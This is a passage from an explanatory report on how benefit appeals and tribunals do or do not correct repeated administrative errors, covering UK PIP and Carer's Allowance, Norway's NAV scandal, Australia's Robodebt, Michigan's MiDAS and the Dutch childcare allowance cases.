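No published series seems to follow refused PIP claimants from decision to hearing by condition, age, ethnicity, first language or access to advice. JUSTICE has called for better data on claimants' protected characteristics, the legal term for attributes such as race, age and disability. The DWP already knows every claimant's age and main condition, so it could calculate appeal rates for those without asking claimants for more information, but rates by ethnicity, first language and access to advice would be harder to calculate.

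The limited evidence comes mostly from interviews, and it is mixed. People with mental health conditions were particularly likely to ask for a reconsideration because they disagreed with the assessment, which they felt had concentrated on physical problems. But they were also especially likely to say they didn't appeal because the process was harmful to their health. They might therefore be over-represented at reconsideration and under-represented at the tribunal.

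A language barrier can also either prompt a challenge or prevent one. One claimant in the DWP's 2026 research lost their interpreter twenty minutes into the assessment, couldn't explain their condition fully, and challenged the decision for that reason. Claimants with limited English relied on relatives or translation apps to understand the letter. Someone without a relative to help may have just as bad an assessment and never find out how to object.

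In the 2018 survey, 69% of people who appealed had found the information about appeals in the reconsideration letter clear, compared with 55% of those who didn't appeal. Clear information may have encouraged people to appeal, or those who already meant to appeal may have read the letter more carefully.

Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* that burdens both result from inequality and cause it. The PIP interviews are consistent with that, but 37 interviews and a survey of people willing to answer questions can't show how much more often one group gives up than another.

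### What American office closures did to disability claims

The best causal evidence on who drops out when a process becomes harder comes from applications for disability benefits in the United States, not from appeals. Local Social Security Administration offices help people file claims and often collect their medical records, but they don't decide who is disabled. The agency closed 118 of these offices after 2000, and *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) uses the closures to measure the effect of making help harder to reach.

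Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost an office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Comparing them with areas that kept an office would have been misleading, because the agency tended to close offices that served fewer people. Nothing the researchers could observe consistently predicted when an office would close, and applications in the two sets of areas had followed parallel trends beforehand. The closures therefore probably caused any gap that opened afterward.

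Applications fell by 10% and awards by 16%, and both stayed lower for at least two years. That was 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per postal area each quarter. If the closures didn't change the results of people who still applied, the extra difficulty mainly discouraged people with good claims, since about four in five of the missing applicants would have received benefits, compared with a little over half of applicants in the comparison areas.

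| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Awarded at first decision, not expected to improve | 3% |
| Awarded at first decision, might improve | 17% |
| Refused at first, awarded on appeal | 34% |
| Never awarded | 5% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| Finished high school | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Aged under 50 | 13% |
| Aged 50 or over | 5% |

The largest fall was among people like Dawn, who qualify but need an appeal to prove it. That 34% depends on Deshpande and Li's assumption that a closure didn't change what happened to people after they applied, because the study classifies them by that outcome. If people who lost their local office also became less likely to appeal, some who would have won on appeal ended up in the "never awarded" group. The closures would then have deterred fewer of these people from applying than the 34% suggests but stopped more of them from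 appealing, and they would have gone without the benefit either way.

Applications also fell by 12% among people with mental conditions, twice the fall among people with conditions such as back pain. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices, although the average wait to see someone rose by less than five minutes. They attribute only 4% to the longer drive and the other 42% to the remaining burdens of switching offices.

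Economists had sometimes hoped for the reverse, that a tedious process might put off people with little need and leave more money for everyone else. Deshpande and Li cite a field experiment in Indonesia in which requiring households to apply in person for a welfare programme disproportionately screened out richer ones. Whether a burden removes weak claims or strong ones therefore depends on the kind of burden and the people facing it.

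The American percentages don't carry over to PIP appeals. Anyone deciding whether to appeal has already completed a form, usually had an assessment, and gone through a reconsideration. The people most easily put off may already have dropped out, but those who remain may be exhausted. The study does show, though, that the people who drop out of a disability process aren't necessarily those who needed it least.

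### Do people stop because they accept the decision?

When criticised over the high success rate at tribunals, the DWP points out that few decisions go to appeal. Disability Rights UK says this implies that most people who don't appeal have no complaint, but that the DWP's own research shows many stop for other reasons.

The survey by Barry and colleagues can support both sides. Of the people who didn't ask for a reconsideration, 60% were happy with their award, and only 10% mentioned stress. But up to two thirds of the people who didn't ask for a reconsideration of an initial decision made from 2021 to 2025 had an award. If the group surveyed was similar, 60% could be happy even if hardly anyone who was refused an award was happy.

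A better argument for the opposing view is that people who are badly assessed do seem to challenge the decision. In the same survey, 72% of those who felt they hadn't had enough time to explain their condition asked for a reconsideration, compared with 28% of those who felt they had. If lack of time leads to wrong decisions, many of the people affected are challenging them. But Barry and colleagues warn that people refused an award were more critical of every part of the assessment, so the refusal may explain both the criticism and the challenge.

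People can also say they accept a decision when they have only lost hope. In one of CPAG's examples, an adviser for blind and partially sighted people asked for a reconsideration on behalf of a man refused attendance allowance. An official rang the man, explained the decision and asked whether he wanted to continue. He said no because he saw no point. The DWP could have recorded him as satisfied with the decision, but his adviser persisted and he won the benefit on appeal. CPAG is a charity and picks cases that support its argument, so this one shows only that officials can mistake lost hope for acceptance.

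Sincere acceptance doesn't make a decision right either. Dawn could believe that four points was fair and still be entitled to twelve. An interviewer can't ask her about an error she hasn't noticed, and explaining the rules might make her notice it. Felstiner and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for research on people who don't know they have been harmed.

We could learn more from an experiment than from another survey. The DWP could offer an adviser to help with an appeal to a random half of the people whose reconsideration had failed. Any extra appeals from that half would come from people who would otherwise have stopped. If these appeals succeeded about as often as those of ordinary appellants with similar help, the burden of appealing had been keeping out people with good cases. If they mostly failed, the people who would have stopped had judged their chances well.

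Such an experiment would still miss people who turned down the adviser and the far larger number who never asked for a reconsideration. Only a random audit of unchallenged refusals could show how many were wrong.

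## Do agencies correct an error that repeats across many cases?

A successful appeal could help the people who gave up, if the DWP used it to find a faulty rule and then reviewed everyone else's case. Suppose the DWP's guidance misreads a descriptor, and 50,000 people lose money as a result. If 5,000 of them appeal and 4,500 win, the DWP pays the 4,500. If it does nothing else, the other 45,500 still have a wrong decision, and the DWP goes on refusing new claimants for the same reason.

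To do better, the DWP would have to notice that the 4,500 appeals had something in common, and its records make that hard. Judges would probably mark most of them as "different conclusion on substantially the same facts", which they also use when a panel and an assessor disagree about how well a claimant can cook. A presenting officer might hear a judge explain the misreading, but the DWP doesn't send one to most hearings.

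The DWP can also lose all 4,500 appeals without having to change its guidance, because a First-tier decision binds nobody outside the case. Only the Upper Tribunal can settle what the descriptor means, and a claimant who has just won has no reason to appeal. The question reaches the Upper Tribunal only if a claimant loses on this point and appeals again, or if the DWP appeals one of its defeats. The misreading can survive without anyone at the DWP hiding it, because an official who considers whether one award of £30 a week is worth a further appeal will usually decide that it isn't.

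The DWP also doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes, because the Ministry of Justice runs the tribunal. The government could charge the DWP for each hearing it loses, but the DWP would still face no charge over the 45,000 people who never appealed.

Robert Thomas, who wrote the survey of administrative justice with Tomlinson (a different Thomas ran the experiment with 66 tribunal panels), treats this as a problem of organisational learning, meaning whether a department changes how it works after challenges reveal its mistakes. Departments have many cases to learn from, since administrative tribunals hold more than twice as many hearings as the civil and criminal courts combined (Thomas 2014, *Administrative Justice, Better Decisions, and Organisational Learning*). In his 2015 *Public Law* article of the same name, Thomas traces poor decisions to officials who don't collect all the relevant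 facts or who misinterpret the rules or guidelines.

If an error comes from missing facts, officials can ask claimants more questions, as the DWP began to do at reconsideration in 2019. More questions may not help if the guidance is wrong, because officials will still misapply the rule to the answers. The agency then has to rewrite the guidance and trace the people whose claims it decided under the old version.

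### How MH and RJ reached the Upper Tribunal

Dawn got her twelve points for journeys because of an earlier claimant, known as MH. When PIP began in 2013, the DWP took the descriptors about following a route to be about navigation, so that they covered people who couldn't see the road or remember the way. Under that reading, claimants could score points for anxiety if they needed prompting or couldn't face any journey, but they couldn't get the twelve points for needing company on a familiar route.

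Claimants disputed this on appeal, and by 2015 individual Upper Tribunal judges had given conflicting answers, so the Upper Tribunal assigned three judges to MH's case. In November 2016 they ruled that a person meets the descriptor if their distress is so overwhelming that they can't follow a route without someone else.

The RJ ruling followed in March 2017 and concerned safety. The DWP had treated an activity as unsafe only if harm was more likely than not. On that test, a man with epilepsy who has a seizure once a fortnight would count as able to bathe safely alone, because he will probably not have a seizure during any given bath, even though one in the water could kill him. Three judges ruled that officials must consider how serious the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

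In both cases, claimants exposed the error by pursuing their own appeals to a second tribunal, more than three years after the benefit began. The appeal system worked as its defenders hope, though slowly. Luck also helped, because the MH point might have taken longer to settle if the first judges to consider it had agreed with the DWP.

The DWP accepted RJ but tried to undo MH. In March 2017 ministers changed the regulations so that most of the points for following a route no longer applied to people whose difficulty came from psychological distress. A claimant represented by the Public Law Project challenged the change, and in December 2017 the High Court struck it down as discriminatory. The following month ministers stopped defending the change and promised to review existing claims. They estimated that up to 220,000 people would benefit.

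### The search for people owed money

The DWP began checking files for both rulings in June 2018. By that November it had cleared 140,000 cases and paid arrears in 1,000 of them, averaging about £4,500 each, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2018), Parliament's official record. By November 2021 it had made 8,200 payments worth £42 million, according to another statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021). By 30 November 2022 officials had reviewed 990,000 cases against MH and 1.1 million against RJ, according to figures the DWP gave to a parliamentary committee. They had made 8,400 payments, only about 200 more than a year earlier, and about 4,300 of the total were because of MH.

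The MH search led to a payment in about one in 230 cases and reached about 2% of the 220,000 people in the early estimate. Either the ruling affected far fewer people than ministers expected, or the search missed most of them.

There are good reasons to expect a low rate. The DWP searched widely, including both people whom assessors had recorded as having overwhelming psychological distress and people with a psychiatric disorder among their main conditions, many of whom can walk to the shops alone. The 220,000 figure was a forecast made before officials had checked the files. Ministers had no incentive to estimate low, because they had defended the 2017 regulations partly by citing the ruling's cost. If the forecast included people who would claim in later years, a search of old files could not have found them all.

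But the method was poorly suited to finding the error. A case manager reviewed each file, and most of the assessments dated from when the DWP thought that anxiety couldn't earn these points. Assessors who believed that had little reason to ask a frightened claimant whether anyone went out with her. If Dawn had claimed in 2015, her file would have recorded that she went to the shop most days, and a case manager rereading it in 2019 would have found nothing to change.

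The DWP wrote to most of the other claimants covered by the exercise instead of reviewing their files. The letters let people supply missing information, but only if they understood that a ruling about journeys applied to them and had the energy to respond. A lack of understanding or energy also stops people from challenging a decision in the first place.

Other rulings led to similar searches, with very different results. The MM ruling, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2019, concerned the meaning of "social support". KT and SH concerned whether deaf people can wash or bathe safely, and LB concerned help with managing treatment.

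| Ruling | Cases reviewed | Payments | Payments per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT and SH | 4,000 | 4,000 | About 100 |
| MM (to August 2023) | 79,000 | 14,000 | 18 |
| MH | 990,000 | 4,300 | 0.4 |
| RJ | 1.1 million | 4,100 | 0.4 |
| LB | 44,000 | Fewer than 100 | Less than 0.3 |

Nearly every KT and SH case led to a payment because the deciding fact was already on file. According to UK Parliament, the DWP looked at people it had previously assessed as needing an aid to hear. After the ruling, that assessment was almost enough to establish that they couldn't bathe safely alone. For MM, the DWP looked at people assessed as needing "prompting", who were also close to the right group. By August 2023 it had paid £74 million, according to a statement on the UK Parliament website, and had identified about 326,000 cases to review in all. It had started with people who were terminally ill or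 had recently died, so the early rate may not be typical.

A low rate does not always mean a bad search. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise completion statistics for LB, MAM and LB DAT decisions* reports fewer than 100 payments for LB, but that ruling may have affected few people.

Northern Ireland ran its own exercise to apply the MH and RJ rulings. By the end of November 2018, the Department for Communities had cleared 10,900 cases and made about 400 payments, or 3.7%. Britain's rate at almost the same date was 0.7%. Northern Ireland may have started with the cases most likely to lead to payments, or had more people with the relevant conditions. But its rate was about five times higher under the same rulings and for nearly the same benefit, which suggests that the result depended heavily on how officials searched.

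The low yield is therefore good evidence that few files contained enough to justify a higher award, but weak evidence that few people deserved one. If reviewers missed one deserving person in every hundred whose files they closed without paying, they missed about 9,900 people under MH, more than twice as many as they found. The DWP could have tested this cheaply by phoning a few hundred people chosen at random from the closed cases and asking how they get to places.

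DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM completion report at 17 November 2025* counts the reviews that officials changed when claimants asked for a reconsideration. These changes reveal some of the mistakes in the search, but again only for people who challenged the result.

Even the people the DWP found did not get back everything they lost. When a test case shows that officials have misread the law, the rules generally limit arrears to the period after the ruling. Someone wrongly refused in 2014 could receive money under MH from November 2016, but not for the two years before.

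### Ten years of wrong guidance on carers' earnings

Carer's Allowance now pays £86.45 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. Carers may do some paid work, but if they earn even one pound over a set limit, they lose the whole allowance for that week.

The result therefore depends heavily on how officials treat uneven pay. Suppose the limit were £200 a week and a carer earned £180, £210, £170, £220 and £190 over five weeks. If officials average her pay, it comes to £194 and she keeps the allowance throughout. If they look at each week separately, she was over the limit twice and owes £172.90. If this pattern continues for three years before anyone tells her, the debt grows to more than £5,000.

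The law sets out when officials should average irregular earnings. Between April 2015 and September 2025, the DWP's guidance on such earnings was unclear and did not accurately reflect that law, according to Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts*. Officials who followed the guidance could demand money from carers who had kept to the rules.

A Guardian investigation led by Patrick Butler exposed how many carers had fallen into debt and what it did to them, according to *Carer’s Allowance overpayments inquiry* (2025), a comment from the Centre for Care, a British research centre. The government then asked Liz Sayce, a disability policy expert, to examine the overpayments. Her *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2025) devotes a chapter to the averaging of earnings. The Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid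 carers with Carer’s Allowance overpayments* (2026) says she found that the main cause was widespread systemic problems, not fraud or individual mistakes by carers.

Carers had a right of appeal throughout those ten years. A tribunal applies the regulations and can disregard the DWP's guidance, so a panel that worked through the averaging rules could have cancelled a carer's debt. But the panel would have seen only one carer's payslips and disputed debt, with no way to tell whether an official had made a mistake or followed the guidance. However many carers won this way, their appeals did not lead the DWP to correct the guidance before 2025.

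This error was also unusually hard for its victims to notice. Dawn knows that the DWP has refused her something, but a carer who receives a repayment demand is told that she broke a rule. Her payslips seem to confirm it, since she did earn more than the limit in some weeks. She is likely to blame herself, or her employer for offering an extra shift. To suspect the DWP, she would have to know that the law sometimes requires averaging earnings and that officials had the wrong instructions.

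The DWP moved much faster once an outsider had examined the guidance. Sayce's report is dated 21 July 2025, and the period of faulty guidance ended six weeks later, on 2 September. The government published the review that November and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations. In April 2026 it set out plans to reassess cases in which officials may have used the faulty guidance (UK Parliament, 2026). DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* gives the period covered as 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025 and says that carers may get a refund. Tens of thousands of carers could have a debt reduced, cancelled or refunded.

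This search should have a better chance of success than the one for MH. The DWP recorded a debt for each of these mistakes, so officials can work from a list of debtors instead of guessing from a diagnosis who might have been wronged. They can then compare dated earnings with a fixed limit. Finding pay records from as far back as 2015 will be the hard part. The list will not include carers who reduced their hours or gave up the allowance because they believed the wrong rule.

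### The rule that Norway's courts also got wrong

British tribunals could at least have corrected the carers' debts. In Norway, an error survived because the people who reviewed the decisions shared it.

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), so it applies many European Union rules even though it is not an EU member. One of these rules, in force in Norway in its current form since June 2012, lets people entitled to cash sickness benefits keep them while staying in another EEA country. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, nevertheless required people receiving sickness benefit, a work assessment allowance, or a benefit for those caring for a sick relative to stay in Norway or get permission before leaving. It stopped payments to people who had been in Spain or Italy, for example, demanded the money back, and reported some of them to the police for fraud.

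These cases received far more legal attention than a typical PIP appeal. NAV's appeals unit and the National Insurance Court, an independent appeal body, reviewed some of them. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and criminal courts also handled cases that ended in convictions. When NAV and the government made the scandal public in October 2019, they said that courts had wrongly convicted at least 48 people, 36 of whom had gone to prison, and that about 2,400 had faced wrongful demands for repayment.

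Nearly everyone involved started from the Norwegian statute, which seemed clear, and asked whether the person had left the country without permission, which most had. A defendant could dispute the dates or say they hadn't understood the rule, but neither argument would lead a judge to ask whether the rule was valid. A commission led by the law professor Finn Arnesen reported in 2020 that the failure extended across the whole legal system, from the ministry and NAV to lawyers, judges and academics. It also found that Norway had been misapplying European law since 1994, when the agreement on the European Economic Area took effect.

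The National Insurance Court eventually found the mistake while hearing ordinary appeals. In June 2017 it ruled that the requirement to stay in Norway conflicted with the European rule, and it decided several later cases the same way. NAV paid the people who had won and kept applying the requirement to everyone else. In late 2018 the court told NAV that it was considering asking for an opinion from the EFTA Court, which interprets these rules for Norway. NAV seriously reconsidered its position only after that. It changed its practice in March 2019, 21 months after the first ruling against it, and the public learned of the error seven months later.

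The appeals in Norway therefore failed in two ways. Until 2017 they didn't detect the error, because nobody with the power to correct it was asking the right question. After that they detected it repeatedly, but NAV treated each defeat as applying only to that claimant. Better feedback might have avoided most of those 21 months, but it couldn't have helped during the years when NAV kept winning.

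Norway's Supreme Court returned to the matter in 2021 and, after asking the EFTA Court for an opinion, acquitted a man who had been convicted over trips to Italy he took before the 2012 rule came into force. The ruling meant that the error also covered earlier years, so NAV and the prosecutors had to reopen more people's cases.

### What the Timms Review recommended

The Timms Review of PIP asked claimants directly, and tens of thousands responded to its call for evidence. Its interim report of July 2026 concluded that the problems were "systemic, rather than individual or case-specific", because so many people had described the same ones. Asking claimants is a sensible way to look for common causes without relying on appeals, but it has its own selection effect, since people with a grievance are more likely to reply.

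The final report of DWP's *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment*, dated 24 November 2026, found PIP unfit for purpose in three respects. The assessment concentrates on what people can't do and doesn't properly reflect conditions that fluctuate or add up. Awards don't consistently match people's extra costs. The benefit leaves too little room for personalised help.

These are largely criticisms of the rules. An assessor could apply every descriptor correctly and still produce an award that the review would consider inadequate. Such an award isn't a wrong decision in the sense used here, and a tribunal couldn't correct it, because tribunals have to apply the same descriptors.

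The Timms Review (2026) published draft recommendations in September that called for a framework to govern how the DWP makes and corrects decisions and handles appeals. It proposed stronger auditing of the assessment companies and a system for passing on what reconsiderations and appeals reveal, so that decisions become more consistent and assessors more accountable. Complaints would count towards the companies' performance measures.

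The final report kept at least the central idea. According to the summary in Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026), the report recommends that the DWP look at its past mistakes and try not to repeat them. The summary also states that over a quarter of the PIP decisions "that are checked are wrong". That figure appears to be the share of reconsiderations that change an award, so it covers only decisions that claimants disputed.

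A feedback system could have helped in Norway after 2017. To help with PIP, it would need to include much more than the main reason a judge picks from a list. If the tribunal told the DWP that Dawn's assessor hadn't asked who goes out with her, and 200 other panels reported the same omission, the DWP could add the question to its manual. But because the proposed feedback comes from reconsiderations and appeals, it would miss errors that claimants don't challenge or that panels also make.

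Another of the review's draft recommendations was that the DWP record health conditions beyond a claimant's primary one, in order to understand inequities between groups. About three quarters of PIP claimants report more than one condition. This recommendation might do more for people who never complain, because fuller records would make it easier to find those affected by the next ruling like MH. Officials would still have to contact them.

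In *How the Timms Review can unlock opportunity for disabled people* (Bannister, 2026), the food bank charity Trussell argues for guidance that reflects tribunal case law and for stronger external scrutiny of the DWP. Both would have been relevant to the carers, whose problem came to light through a newspaper and an independent reviewer.

Ministers immediately accepted two changes, the fast-track route and fewer repeat reviews, but neither concerns learning from challenges. The review's terms also require its recommendations to fit within existing forecasts of PIP spending, and Disability News Service's *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026) reports fears that some claimants will lose money. The spending limit gives the department a financial reason not to search thoroughly for people it has underpaid. Ministers had expected the MH ruling to cost billions of pounds, but the search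 that followed cost little because it found few underpaid claimants.

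## What did appeals do when automated systems made the errors?

Officials at the DWP misjudged carers' earnings one file at a time. Software can repeat a mistake across hundreds of thousands of files within a few years, so tribunals should see it often enough to recognise it. In Australia, tribunal members recognised such a mistake more than 400 times, but the government carried on. In the Netherlands, the highest court for such cases accepted a harsh reading of the law for eight years. In Michigan, poor notices kept people from appealing in time. In Britain, phone calls, journalists and MPs forced a change before appeals could.

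Most Robodebt decisions in Australia and many fraud findings in Michigan were automated, meaning that software made them alone. The Dutch and British systems picked out people for officials to act on, so those decisions were algorithm-assisted.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australians who work part-time or casually while on benefits often have to report their earnings every fortnight, because the earnings may reduce that fortnight's payment. The tax office has annual pay figures from employers. Robodebt, the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2020, divided those figures evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings. If the average was higher than the reported earnings, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed overpayment.

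Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight. (The real rates were more complicated.) Suppose also that a claimant, Mia, works at a café all year. For half the year she is busy and claims nothing. In the quiet half she works one short shift a fortnight, reports her pay correctly and claims the benefit.

| Per fortnight | Busy half (13 fortnights) | Quiet half (13 fortnights) |
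|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$1,900 | A$100 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$175 |

Mia earned A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, her benefit should have fallen by half of A$850, or A$425, in each quiet fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$5,525. The scheme also charged a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the total to A$6,077.50, although Mia owes nothing.

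The division is correct, but it counts A$900 of busy-season pay in each fortnight when she was claiming. The same method would give the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. A researcher who reported to the later public inquiry points out in an Austaxpolicy article that many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Australians lost money because a program averaged their pay when the law almost never allowed it, unlike the British carers, who lost money when officials failed to average uneven pay as the law required.

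Before Robodebt, the government also compared benefit and tax records, but officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked the claimant and the employer for more information (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Under Robodebt they stopped, and Mia would have to find the payslips that disproved the debt. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips several years old. If Mia didn't reply, the government could send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

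The robodebt scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to a statement from the Prime Minister of Australia. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

#### What the tribunal decided

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second-tier hearing, and the tribunal usually published those decisions.

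In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first tier, asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department sent nobody, and its written submissions skipped two of the questions and didn't consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The government's own lawyers had given similar advice in December 2014, before the scheme began.

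Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to Kyrou, a judge who was the tribunal's president when he gave these figures. (Other counts of the adverse rulings vary. A minister gave 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and Carney has referred to 220.)

The tribunal therefore rejected averaging in about four out of five of the decisions that addressed it. But those 431 decisions were fewer than one for every thousand victims. As with PIP's 65% and 3%, an official could have found an alarming or a reassuring figure in the same results.

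The department didn't appeal against any of the adverse rulings. Its lawyers had found no legal error in them, which would normally be a reason to change the scheme, but the department kept averaging on the basis that some tribunal members still accepted the method. That disagreement was a good reason to ask the second tier for a ruling, but a ruling would probably have become public. In May 2018 an official advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. In a 2023 article from the University of Sydney, Carney accuses the government of having "gamed" the tribunal.

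The department also didn't tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. Each new claimant had to start the argument again, usually without knowing that others had won it. The law required the department's most senior official to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but even that official didn't learn of the adverse rulings.

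Some of this was ordinary neglect. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she hadn't read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and nobody needed to read them all, because a list of the reasons the department had lost would have had averaging near the top.

#### The court case and the inquiry

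The scheme failed once claimants challenged it in the Federal Court, where the government couldn't keep the result private. The government cancelled one claimant's debt, Madeleine Masterton's, before the court could rule. It also dropped Deanna Amato's debt, but they still disagreed about interest on the money it had taken from her, so the case continued. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging could not establish that she owed the debt, and the court declared the debt invalid. The government ended the scheme the following year.

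A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. Several were about learning from appeals, including that the department identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions that settle significant points of law. The commissioner wrote in the preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), that neither the tribunal nor the ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government, had presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* reports that the inquiry also found that officials had ignored advice that averaging was illegal and had sometimes colluded to hide it.

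That evidence reopened the question of compensation. Victims had settled a class action with the government in November 2020, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. According to a timeline from their lawyers, reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices, the inquiry uncovered documents the government hadn't handed over during the case. In September 2024 the victims appealed against the settlement so they could accuse officials of knowingly acting unlawfully. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

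Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel whose decisions other members must consider. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. But it would have had to keep settling, and the president could have warned ministers about the pattern.

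### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to handle unemployment benefits. It compared claimants' reports with those of employers. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Many people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. Government Technology reports that the system decided cases dating back to 2007. After a fraud finding, a claimant could owe the original payment plus a penalty of four times that amount.

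Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later re-examined 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided those 22,427 cases on its own, so the 93% doesn't apply to all 53,633.

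Staff had been involved in roughly 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. These figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual pay. Someone who worked for the first month of a quarter and then honestly claimed benefits could appear to have worked throughout it.

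The lower reversal rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but the cases they handled may also have been different. Nearly half of the reviewed fraud findings in which an employee took some part were still wrong, so an employee's involvement didn't make a finding reliable.

#### An overturn rate close to the error rate

Appeal results in Michigan correctly indicated that the system's fraud findings were unreliable. A state audit found that appeal bodies upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If they overturned the rest, the overturn rate was 92%, almost the same as the 93% error rate in the re-examined cases.

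The selection effect can only be small when nearly every decision is wrong. If 93% of all findings are false and falsely accused people are five times as likely to appeal as guilty ones, about 99% of the findings under appeal are false, only six points more than among all findings. If 10% of all findings were false, the same difference in appeal rates would raise the share of false findings among appeals to 36%.

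It is still odd that the overturn rate wasn't higher than the error rate. The two figures may cover different mixes of cases, and appeal bodies probably made some mistakes of their own. Falsely accused people may also have been no more likely to appeal than guilty ones, because they didn't know about the accusation. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not adequately notified people accused of fraud, which kept them from appealing in time. An innocent person who first learned of the fraud finding when the state took her tax refund could already have missed the deadline.

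The agency could have acted on the appeal results without knowing any of this. An overturn rate above 90% is a very good reason to check a few hundred unchallenged cases, even though it can't prove that a similar share of all findings are false.

The automated findings stopped in August 2015, after claimants had brought a federal lawsuit and while the state's auditor was examining the system. Boing Boing (2016), quoting a news report, dates the switch to staff review to the period leading up to the auditor's report. But more than half of the flagged cases were still unexamined when the state announced the 93% figure in December 2016, and Congressman Sander Levin called for a full review (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

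### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Dutch parents who work can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. In about 2009 the office began to check more systematically and to demand money back, often for several years of payments at once. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

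A legal rule produced the largest debts in what people often call an algorithm scandal. The algorithm was a risk-scoring model that the office used from 2013 to choose which applications an official should check. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a person's score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A special team of officials chose the targets for the office's group fraud investigations into parents who had used the same childminding agency.

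The model and the investigations affected who came under suspicion, but the outcome for a parent with incomplete paperwork depended on what lawyers came to call the "all or nothing" approach. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid all their childcare costs lost their right to the whole year's allowance.

One couple received €15,937 for 2014 and couldn't account for €2,174 of it. Under the strict approach they had to repay the full amount, when a proportionate approach would have required roughly €2,174. In another case, a parent had to repay thousands of euros because of a €190 gap.

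#### What the judges did

Parents could object to the benefits office, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court. The division received 1,875 appeals about childcare allowance between 2008 and 2020 and ruled on 1,591. About 1,000 of those rulings concerned parents whose allowance the office had cut to zero. The division reviewed its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare allowance cases"; Raad van State, 2021).

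The judges had little reason to object in the first cases, in 2011 and 2012. Many parents couldn't prove they had paid anything, and some childminding agencies were fraudulent. In one case the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The law didn't specify what should happen when parents proved only part of their costs, and the legislature had deliberately left out a hardship clause. The division accepted the office's strict reading and then applied it to parents whose unproven costs were much smaller.

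The district court in Rotterdam disagreed, ruling that repayments should be proportionate, and wrote to the division to explain why. Judges from the two courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the division never answered it and didn't address Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings. The division debated the strict approach internally in 2014 and 2016 and kept it both times. Some members told the review that colleagues had put so much weight on consistency that it was hard to object to unjust results.

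The judges also relied too much on what the benefits office told them. When they asked how families would cope, its representatives regularly replied that parents could have an affordable payment plan. But the office ignored some debts when it calculated what a family could afford. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, so these judges saw little of the consequences.

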